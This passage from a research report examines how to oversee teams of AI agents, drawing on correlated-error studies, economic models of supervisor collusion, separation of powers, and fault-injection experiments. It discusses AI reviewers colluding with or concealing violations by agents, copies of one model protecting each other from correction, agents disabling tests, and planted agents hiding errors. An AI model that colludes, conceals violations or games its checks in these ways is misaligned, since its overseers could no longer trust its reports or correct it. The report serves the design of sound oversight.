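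Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The models in both studies are now old, but a 2026 study also found correlated errors in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. In the three-checker example, a correlation of 0.56 would raise the veto's miss rate from 0.1 percent to 5.6 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because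 errors may overlap more or less when models spot violations than when they choose between two answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested Condorcet's prediction with nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli expressed the overlap in the models' errors as an effective number of votes. By this measure, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *n* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

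The nine-judge majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent. Part of the gap may arise because people themselves disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

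For average accuracy, one good supervisor can do as well as a panel of nine at a ninth of the cost. On RewardBench, the best judge in Kohli's panel scored 95.5 percent, while the panel as a whole scored 92.7. But to find out which judge is best, the company has to test them on cases with known answers.

The nine judges look more useful when their disagreement is used to flag items for review. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51. On the other 229, at least one judge had the right answer but was outvoted. Under a hybrid design in which peers call a supervisor only when they disagree, these nine would have passed 319 items without a call, about 29 of them wrongly, and the supervisor would have had to read the other 681. This would cut the supervisor's reading by about a third but miss errors on about 3 percent of all items. If the judges'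 errors were independent, all nine would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

### Checkers that favor their own model's work

A checker can share errors with the agent whose work it checks, as well as with other checkers. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own developer.

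Similarity between models matters beyond whether they share a developer. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a narrower and more controlled test. Twelve models read programs and judged whether each would pass a set of tests. The correct answers came from running the tests. GPT-5's verdicts were 97 percent correct overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass a failing program it had written itself as one written by an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and one of the Qwen models was slightly harsher on its own programs.

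One possible explanation is that a better programmer makes subtler mistakes. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups. On simpler instructions, such as a ban on commas, most models showed little measurable bias. Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it, and including accurate judges mattered more than using judges from many developers.

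Findings conflict on whether hiding who wrote an answer would stop AI judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight models that ranked medical answers favored their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and explicit knowledge of who wrote the answer did not explain the effect. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who wrote the answers. Labeling an answer "self" or "other" raised or lowered its score, even when the label was false.

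The difference may come from what the models judged. Chae and colleagues used selections instead of written text to remove stylistic clues, which both medical answers and code contain. Hiding names is easy and removes the effect of labels, but a reviewer may still recognize, or simply prefer, code that looks like its own.

This counts against peer review in a group built on one model, where every reviewer is a copy of the author. A supervisor built on a different model avoids the direct form of the bias, and so does pairing each author with a reviewer built on a different model.

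### Different developers, prompts and information

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Small models from the same family shared noticeably more errors than those from different families on one set of questions, but slightly fewer on another.

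The coding experiment fits this. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65 percent) when they came from the same agent system, and in 87 of 158 pairs (55 percent) when they came from different systems.

Changing the prompts helped even less. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the answers and added randomness, and the nine judges were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94 and made the panel less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in error correlation between judges given the same style of prompt and judges given different styles. Neither study tested whether it would help to give the judges different jobs, such as having one look only for security holes and another only for disabled tests.

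Giving checkers different information may be more promising, but there is little evidence for it. Bisconti and colleagues call for separate paths of observation but don't test them, and every judge in the experiments of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues read the same material. The argument is that a reviewer that reads the log of an agent's actions would see that the agent switched a test off and on again, which a reviewer that reads only the finished code may miss. But the two reviewers can still make the same mistake if they work from the same ambiguous rules.

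N-version programming raises the same issue, because all the programmers work from one specification. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguity in the specification. Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already been corrected after an earlier experiment, and they did not think it caused the shared failures in theirs. Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much the shared specification contributes to such failures.

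### Is a weaker but different checker better?

If strong models share their blind spots, a weaker model with other blind spots might add more than another strong one. For two checkers, the chance that both miss a violation is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues' results supply plausible correlations: 0.56 among their three strongest judges and 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. Suppose that the first checker misses 10 percent of violations and that either checker can block.

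| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong, similar | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Stronger, similar | 5% | 0.56 | 4.2% |
| Much weaker, different | 30% | 0.07 | 4.0% |

The weak checker misses three times as many violations as the first one, but adding it still helps more than adding an equally strong copy would. It also helps slightly more than a checker that misses only 5 percent. But if either checker can veto a change, the weak checker's false alarms also block proper changes. If it flags 15 percent of proper changes, the pair blocks about 19 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the two similar checkers with false alarm rates of 5 percent each. Letting the strong checker overrule the weak one would remove many of these false alarms, but it would also let through violations in the strong checker's blind spot.

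With majority voting the evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models and measured how often the majority was right, both on the RewardBench pairs and on 300 pairs from a safety dataset:

| Judges | RewardBench | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Six frontier models | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 91.5% | 71.3% |
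| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 only | 93.3% | 68.0% |

Adding the small models improved the vote of the six frontier models on both sets. On RewardBench, using only the three strongest judges worked better still. On the safety pairs, where frontier models had little advantage, the mixed group did best. The gaps between the mixed group and the top three were 7 pairs on one set and 10 on the other, so they could easily change with a different sample. Weaker but different judges seem most useful where the strong ones are not much more accurate.

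Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. When a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, it gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes at the start. This link was much weaker after adjusting for differences in accuracy. The result also concerns what a model can learn from a teacher, which may not match what a checker can catch.

A company can measure the overlap between its checkers by planting known violations in the review queue. If it plants 300 and three independent checkers each miss 10 percent, usually no more than one violation will get past all three. With the 30 percent blind spot, about nine would. Confirming that joint failures are very rare is much harder than finding a blind spot this large. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot establish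 independence in systems that must almost never fail.

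## Collusion and separated powers in economic and political theory

A checker can miss a violation because it shares the agent's blind spot. It can also notice a violation and still pass it, because the agent offers something in return or because both want the same outcome. Since the 1980s, economists have modeled such deals between supervisors and the people they supervise. Constitutional writers had already spent two centuries studying officials who are meant to restrain one another. Work in both fields shows when a second overseer makes collusion harder and when it makes matters worse.

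### Bribing the supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organization with three levels. (Economists usually date the model to 1986, when a journal published it.) A principal wants work done but cannot watch it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor sees more than the principal does and reports on it. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts arrived.

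If secret deals are impossible, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

Secret payments undo this solution. The worker loses money for every faulty part the engineer reports, so the worker gains by giving the engineer a share of that money to report fewer. Although the fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to lie without a bribe, it also gives no reason to refuse one. In this extreme case the reports are worthless, and the principal would not hire an engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the principal can tie the engineer's pay to something observed later that is related to quality. For a company with coding agents, this could be the number of failures after release.

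The bribe is usually a favor instead of money. Tirole cites a study of French state enterprises in which foremen tended to side with their workers in reports to management and got a calmer workshop in return. Courts don't enforce such bargains, so they depend largely on the two sides dealing with each other again. Organizations can weaken them by keeping relationships short, for instance by rotating supervisors or hiring outside consultants. A company could assign a new AI reviewer to every change and give it no memory of earlier reviews, although agents that share a workspace might still leave each other notes.

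Tirole also uses the model to explain why large organizations rely on rigid rules. A foreman who has no authority to excuse an absence cannot be bribed to excuse one. Similarly, a supervising AI model that cannot waive a failed test cannot collude with the agents it supervises by waiving one, but the test will then also block the occasional change that deserved an exception. Outside auditors are another remedy, but Tirole notes that creating a special police corps to check the police leaves open who checks that corps.

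### The price of silence

Suppose an agent gains 100 if a violation stays hidden, and a fraction *k* of any bribe reaches the supervisor. The rest is lost because hidden favors are an inefficient form of payment. The agent will pay at most 100, so the supervisor can receive at most 100*k*. A reward of more than 100*k* for reporting the violation therefore prevents the deal. If *k* = 0.6, the reward must be more than 60.

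Suppose that two supervisors have seen the violation and either can expose it. The agent must bribe both out of the same 100. If it offers 50 to each, each receives 50*k*, or 30, so a reward of more than 30 each is enough. An unequal split doesn't help the agent, because the supervisor with the smaller bribe will report.

If both supervisors report and both collect, the principal pays as much as before. It can save money by rewarding only the first report. With a reward of 31, each supervisor prefers reporting first to taking a bribe worth 30. But together the supervisors would receive 60 from the agent for staying silent and only 31 from the principal for reporting, so the cheaper scheme works only when they cannot make a binding deal with each other to stay silent.

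The rule for blocking a change also affects the cost of a bribe. With *k* = 0.6, and assuming that every reviewer has noticed the violation, the required rewards are:

| Who can block the change? | Reviewers the agent must bribe | Reward each reviewer needs (more than) | Total if all report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Either of two | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Any one of five | 5 | 12 | 60 |
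| A majority of five | 3 | 20 | 100 |
| Only all five together | 1 | 60 | 300 |

Giving each reviewer a veto is the cheapest way to protect against bribery. If a change needs only one approval, the agent can look for one reviewer who will take a bribe, and the other four add cost without protection.

The results in the table are less favorable to groups when reviewers miss violations. If two reviewers each notice 90 percent of violations independently, exactly one notices in 18 percent of cases. An agent that knows which reviewer noticed can offer that reviewer the whole 100, so a reward of 31 is too small. The company could keep the reward above 60 or hide reviewers' identities from authors.

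Large rewards also tempt supervisors to report violations that never happened, or to demand payment for not doing so. Tirole's 1986 model avoids this by assuming that a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. That assumption holds for a failing test that anyone can rerun, but not for a reviewer's opinion that some code looks suspicious.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor before any inspection not to look. An audit of the reports would find nothing wrong, because none of them is false. In the model, the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. With AI reviewers, planted violations would reveal both kinds of deal, as long as the reviewers cannot tell them from real ones.

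Theory also offers some support for a second supervisor who works alongside the first. In a term paper based on Tirole's model, Xiong finds that adding one always lowers the principal's costs once the principal has made collusion unprofitable. Xiong also considers a supervisor above the first supervisor and finds that adding another level above both is never efficient.

### Splitting the regulator

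A regulator who knows everything about a firm also knows how much the firm would pay to keep that information hidden. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that when a government divides the tasks and means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators, each can have less room for deals at society's expense. Competition between the regulators also makes it easier for the government to prevent collusion.

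Intuitively, a regulator with half of the information has less to sell, because it does not know what the other has found and cannot be sure that its own silence will protect the firm. Laffont and Martimort's result requires the regulators to make "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. This excludes a regulator who gambles on a price so high that only a firm with a great deal to hide would pay it.

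By the same argument, if one model reads an agent's finished code and another reads the log of its actions, each has less to offer a dishonest agent. But neither monitor sees both the code and the log, so both may miss a violation that is visible only when the two are compared.

Separation can have drawbacks even when nobody colludes. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models one regulator that moves first and another that responds. Compared with a single regulator, this arrangement reduces what the firm can earn from its private information but allocates resources less efficiently. Martimort attributes the existence of multiple regulators to governments' limited ability to bind themselves to a policy.

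Collusion can strengthen the case for a single supervisor. If nobody colludes, a principal with unlimited time does at least as well by dealing with everyone directly as by delegating. According to Mookherjee's (2006) survey of this literature, *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, collusion typically widens the range of cases in which delegation does as well as any arrangement could, given what the principal cannot observe. If the supervisor and the agents would rearrange their rewards among themselves anyway, the principal may lose nothing by contracting with the supervisor and letting it set terms for the agents.

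### Madison's two requirements

James Madison addressed the same problem in Federalist No. 51 (1788), an essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution. He argued that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard but thought experience had shown that others were needed.

Madison proposes giving the officials of each branch both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For the same reason, he argues that members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. He thinks the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, so he recommends dividing it into two houses with different methods of election.

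Systems for overseeing AI agents often give a reviewing agent the authority to block a change but no motive to use it. If its training rewarded only finished work, for example, the reviewer has little reason to block anything. Letting an agent choose the reviewers of its own changes also breaks Madison's rule that members of one branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another.

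Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) built an economic model of a version of this argument in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. In the model, officials can abuse their power, and voters can punish them only at the next election. Separating the executive from the legislature helps voters as long as the two bodies have conflicting interests and must both agree before any policy takes effect.

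An earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1996), describes how voters benefit from separation. Each body may reveal information that the other would have kept from voters, and voters can side with the weaker body against the stronger. But separation makes voters worse off if it creates a "common pool" problem, in which several parties draw on one resource and each ignores the harm to the others.

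Suppose a treasury holds 100. Voters can remove an official who takes too much, but they cannot recover the money. Staying in office is worth 60 to a single ruler. The ruler could take all 100 and leave, so voters must tolerate a theft of at least 40 to make staying worthwhile (40 + 60 = 100).

Now two officials share power, and staying in office is worth 30 to each. If each can spend alone, either could take everything the other leaves in the treasury. To prevent this, voters must let each official take 35. An official who stays in office then gets 35 + 30 = 65, as much as from grabbing the 65 that the other leaves. The voters lose 70, instead of the 40 they lose with one official.

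If every payment needs both signatures, neither official can take anything alone, and each has reason to refuse a payment that benefits only the other. The loss can then fall to zero. But if the two agree to split the treasury, each gets 50 by leaving, so voters must again allow each of them 20 for staying, for a total of 40, the same as under one ruler.

| Arrangement | Loss that voters must accept |
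|---|---|
| One ruler | 40 |
| Two officials, each able to spend alone | 70 |
| Two signatures, and the officials collude | 40 |
| Two signatures, and no collusion | 0 |

Something similar could happen with exceptions to a company's rules. Suppose a supervising model may let 10 urgent changes a day skip the tests. If the company adds a second supervisor with the same power, agents can get 20 exceptions a day, and an agent refused by one supervisor can ask the other. If both supervisors must approve each exception, the second limits the first. In the political example, joint approval is never worse than a single ruler, even when the officials collude, but separate powers can be much worse.

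### Who could have prevented the harm?

The *k*-oversight measure counts the agents responsible for a harm, regardless of their motives. An agent is responsible if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate the measure with factories that dump waste into lakes.

Six factories stand around three lakes. Each in turn must dump one load into one of the two lakes it borders. Four factories border each lake, and the fish in a lake die if all four dump there. If one AI agent decides for all six factories, it can always spread the loads evenly, so it is responsible whenever fish die, and the procedure has one-oversight.

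The company then divides the decisions among three agents. The first decides for factories 1 and 4, the second for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. After the first three factories have acted, one of two situations holds:

- **Each lake has one load.** Only two of the remaining factories border any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads, and all the fish survive.
- **One lake has two loads, another has one and the third has none.** Only the lake with two loads is in danger. Two of the remaining factories border it, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by sending its load elsewhere.

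If fish die, two agents could each have prevented it, which gives two-oversight. But the third agent adds no oversight, because two agents are enough for the same result. One can decide for factories 1 to 3 and the other for factories 4 to 6. Each can put one of its three loads into each lake, and the other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake.

This is an instance of the theorem that *k* agents suffice wherever *k*-oversight is possible. The proof assigns each stage a number that works like a distance from harm. Harmful outcomes are numbered 0, a single decision can lower the number by at most 1, and every decision includes an option that does not lower it. If the process starts at *k* or higher, it must pass through *k*, *k* − 1 and so on down to 1 before it can reach harm. One agent gets all decisions at stages numbered 1, another gets those at stages numbered 2, and so on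 up to *k*. Each agent can then prevent harm alone by never choosing an option that lowers the number. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

Dividing control can also undermine oversight by leaving no one responsible for harm. In an example with three factories and three lakes, two loads of pollution are enough to kill the fish in a lake. If the factories choose independently and at the same time, none can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is responsible when they die. Acting in turn doesn't fully solve this, because the second factory can leave the third with only harmful choices. Putting the second and third factories under one company solves it. When a harmful change depends on several steps, one agent with authority over enough of them may therefore be safer than several agents with one step each.

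Mohsen and Naumov state the defense against *k* − 1 colluding rogue agents without proof, but it follows from the definition if honest agents always use a strategy that would prevent harm when they have one. If at most *k* − 1 agents are rogue, at least one of the *k* agents responsible for any harmful outcome is honest. That agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm and would have used it, so the harm cannot happen.

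The assumption requires honest agents to be competent. If an author colludes with one of two reviewers who hold vetoes, only the other reviewer is left to block violations. If that reviewer misses 10 percent of them, that 10 percent will get through.

The model also takes the list of harmful outcomes as given. This is reasonable for dead fish, or for a password in a public file, which a program can find. It is much less reasonable for a new kind of backdoor, because no agent can reliably avoid approving one if nobody knows what it looks like. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could require more oversight for more serious harms, but a company would still have to identify those harms in advance.

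### How large a team can an AI supervisor watch?

Most of these models describe people and institutions, but *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies the principal-agent approach to AI. In its model, a company chooses the number of worker agents, their rewards and whether to add an AI supervisor. The company cannot see how much effort each worker makes. It sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and the noise grows faster than the team. The supervisor can spend resources to make the measure more accurate.

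The agents avoid variable rewards, so noise makes it expensive to motivate them. Ray suggests that this could apply to AI agents because a very low payoff might use up an agent's budget and force it to shut down.

The main result is that the company should respond to changing conditions mostly by adjusting team size, not rewards. Suppose the variance of the noise grows with the square of team size. Ray's formulas then set each worker's reward for an extra unit of measured output at half the price of that unit, however noisy the measure is. If the basic measurement error doubles, the best team size falls to half its previous value without a supervisor and to a quarter with one. In this case, a supervisor pays for itself only if it allows a team more than twice as large.

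When the size of the team is fixed, a supervisor is worth having if measurement is moderately noisy. If measurement is accurate, an automatic system is good enough, and if it is very noisy, motivating the supervisor costs too much. For software, this suggests using ordinary tests wherever they measure quality well and keeping a supervising model for work that is harder to judge. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should watch the best workers, which is a reason not to assign a cheap model to monitor a much stronger one.

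The supervisor in this model can make the measure more precise but cannot raise or lower it. The supervisor's reward rises with the team's measured output, so if it could inflate the measure, as Tirole's engineer can, both it and the workers would gain. Ray's results are therefore a better guide to cost and team size than to collusion.

### Copies that need no bribe

In Tirole's model, the agent and supervisor have different interests and collude because of a bribe. Two copies of one AI model may share a goal from the start. For example, if training gave both a tendency to protect other copies from correction, the supervisor might conceal the agent's violation without any payment or message.

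Suppose instead that concealment is worth 100 to the supervisor as well as to the agent. The supervisor then needs a reward of more than 100 to report, even if the agent offers no bribe. A second supervisor with the same aim also needs more than 100, because its motive to conceal does not depend on getting a share of a limited bribe. Adding the second supervisor therefore doubles the total reward, whereas with separate interests it halved the reward that each one needed.

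It is also unclear what a reward means for an AI agent already in use. A company can pay an engineer for each report, and the engineer will take this into account the next day. Rewards in training instead change how a model tends to behave later. A company can train a supervisor to report violations, but it cannot be sure that the resulting model will respond to a new offer as a paid employee would. Budgets of computing time are closer to wages, if the agent's behavior depends on receiving them.

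Remedies that work by blocking payments, such as rotating reviewers, do little when the supervisor and the agents share aims. Persson and colleagues' requirement of conflicting interests is more useful here. A company could train the supervisor separately to find violations, or use a model from another developer. Either step would give the supervisor a different training history from the agents it checks, though it wouldn't prove that their aims differ.

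### Would varied AI systems collude?

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use very capable AI systems to check one another without the systems colluding. Developers can vary the systems' designs, training and tasks, and can limit what each one knows and remembers. His wider proposal is to build many specialized AI services instead of one general superintelligence. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that the safety of that proposal depends on preventing the services from forming an unwanted collective agent.

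Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could then probably act as one, even if its designers meant them to be rivals.

The two disagree mainly about whether separately built systems would decide independently. Suppose each of ten checkers has an 80 percent chance of joining a deception, and any one of them could expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is only about 11 percent. If each can predict that the others will reach the same decision, the chance could be close to 80 percent. Adding checkers therefore helps a great deal if they decide independently, but hardly at all if they can predict each other in this way.

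Drexler's argument is stronger when a single report is enough and people can verify it. A checker that produces a working demonstration of a backdoor can prove its case even if nine others deny it. If it can offer only its own judgment, people may believe the other nine. Yudkowsky's argument requires abilities that are hard to confirm from outside, such as predicting another system accurately enough to rely on it to stay silent. Experiments can measure how often present models collude, but they cannot settle what much more capable systems would do.

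Secrecy between checkers helps under either view, though less if the checkers can infer what they are not told. Two copies of one model have an advantage in making such inferences, since each can predict the other's decision from its own likely decision.

### When does a group act as one agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way to study this question without deciding what the agents intend. They count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does, both in normal conditions and when circumstances change, by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

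The method compares a detailed model, which describes every member separately, with a simple one, which describes the group as a single decision-maker. A set of rules translates each change in the detailed model, such as a new incentive for one member, into a change in the simple one. The simple model is valid if both models give the same results after every such change. If its decision-maker also responds rationally to a goal, the group acts as one agent with that goal.

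Agents that share a goal may still fail to act as one if they understand each other poorly. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents that each make the best response to the other can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They match the single agent if each has accurate beliefs about the other's goal and assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Copies of one model seem less likely to misunderstand each other.

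A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues show this for actor-critic, a common machine learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries only to get high predictions, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave exactly like one agent that maximizes it. Similarly, an author that tries to please a reviewer and a reviewer that tries to predict test results might together end up pursuing high test scores.

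The way a group makes decisions affects how closely it resembles a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries voting on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same.

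| Voting rule | Error when countries count as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote decides | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as one agent removed about 95 and 89 percent of the error under the first two rules, but did slightly worse than the baseline under the third. Voting can thus make a group behave as if it had a single preference, even if no voter has exactly that preference. A group of reviewers that oversees by vote may behave the same way.

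A group acting as one agent is not necessarily a problem. A company wants its authors and reviewers to work together to produce good code, but not to hide bad code. For debate before a judge, Jørgensen and colleagues warn that the safety argument could fail if the debaters jointly pursue something other than the truth. They also prove that, roughly, a group cannot be an agent in any meaningful sense if none of its members changes its behavior in response to changes elsewhere. This would cover checkers that follow fixed rules, but probably not language models, which adapt to almost anything in their instructions.

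Their framework has not yet been applied to groups of language models, but it suggests an experiment. A company could tighten its checks on disabled tests and watch how the authors and reviewers respond. If authors switch to another violation and reviewers become more lenient about it, a model of one agent with a single goal may predict their behavior better than a model of separate authors and reviewers. Changing the incentives several times would help rule out coincidence.

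## Experiments that place faulty agents in a group

Several research teams have put faulty agents into groups of language models, or let ordinary mistakes arise, and measured how much worse the groups' results became. Most of these experiments measured whether the group solved its task, so they are indirect evidence about oversight. A planted bug that remains in the final answer resembles a violation that a checker missed, but the agents usually had no rules to enforce, and few teams counted false alarms.

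### One faulty worker in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) made an early comparison of six existing systems of two to five agents, grouped by who talks to whom. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next, for instance from analyst to coder to tester. In a flat system, the agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical system, some agents discuss the work and another agent above them decides the result. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, now very old models. Their tasks were writing short programs, solving arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translating, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

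In each run, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty without warning the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it kept doing its job while hiding errors in the output, or left the agent unchanged and corrupted about a fifth of the lines in every message it sent.

Performance fell by an average of 5.5 percent in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 percent in the flat ones and 23.7 percent in the linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and so is more likely to notice a bad one. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical systems, depending on the kind of fault. With only two systems per structure, differences in prompts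 or team size could also explain part of the gap. One linear and one flat system ran only on programming, where performance fell far more than on the other tasks (22.6 percent, against 4.7 percent for translation).

A bigger limitation for choosing between designs is that the experiment didn't test a faulty supervisor. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was always a debater and the judge worked normally. In the other, the faulty agent wrote the solution and a working critic produced the final result. The experiment therefore shows how well a working supervisor protects a group from one bad worker.

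Huang and colleagues then tried two defenses. "Challengers", which resemble a peer check, are the existing agents with an added instruction to dispute messages that look wrong. An "inspector", which resembles a central supervisor, is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table gives the percentage of 164 programming problems that a three-agent linear system solved. Without any fault, the system solved 76.2 percent.

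| Defense | Agent told to hide errors | Errors inserted into messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challengers | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Against the agent with rewritten instructions, the two defenses together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4 percent. The inspector did better against one kind of fault and the challengers against the other, in each case by six or seven problems out of 164. Either defense alone gave most of the benefit, and combining them did slightly better against both kinds of fault. When no agent was faulty, the defenses changed the score by less than two points, so unnecessary corrections did little harm here.

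The wording around an error also mattered. In all six systems, the other agents could accept buggy code if the faulty agent added a comment claiming to have fixed the bug. Obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because they prompted another agent to reread the code and also find older bugs. Experiments with crude sabotage may therefore make a group look safer than it is.

### Ordinary errors in five designs

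*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares how five designs handle the mistakes that models make without any planted faults. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors.) The version revised in 2026 covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six benchmarks that include financial research, web research and software repair.

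The five designs were:

- **Single agent:** one model does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Peer debate:** three agents discuss the task over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Central coordinator:** one agent divides the work among three others, checks what they return and combines it.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

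Every design had the same tools and prompts and about the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A team therefore had to split one agent's budget among all its members.

| Design | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification | Failures compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
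| Peer debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues define two measures of error amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The last column shows this ratio, calculated from the average success rates; Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than those averages imply. Trace-level amplification estimates, from the records of each run, the extra work that coordination failures between agents caused. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level, though people often quote them as if unsupervised agents made 17 times as many mistakes. A single agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

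The second measure, amplification, is hard to interpret. It is highest for the independent agents, which never communicate and which have no coordination failures in the same study's classification of errors. Once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination, amplification had no detectable effect of its own on success rates, although it did have one in combination with the single agent's score. Kim and colleagues apply one amplification value per design to all six benchmarks, so the model had little variation from which to estimate an effect.

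Agents that worked separately without comparing results clearly did badly in the number of tasks solved. Peer debate and central coordination both avoided most of that loss and differed by only 1.4 points. The coordinator was better at preventing some kinds of mistake. It left logical contradictions in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with 11.5 percent for peers and 16.8 percent for independent agents. The hybrid design had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the coordinator and 3.2 percent for peers.

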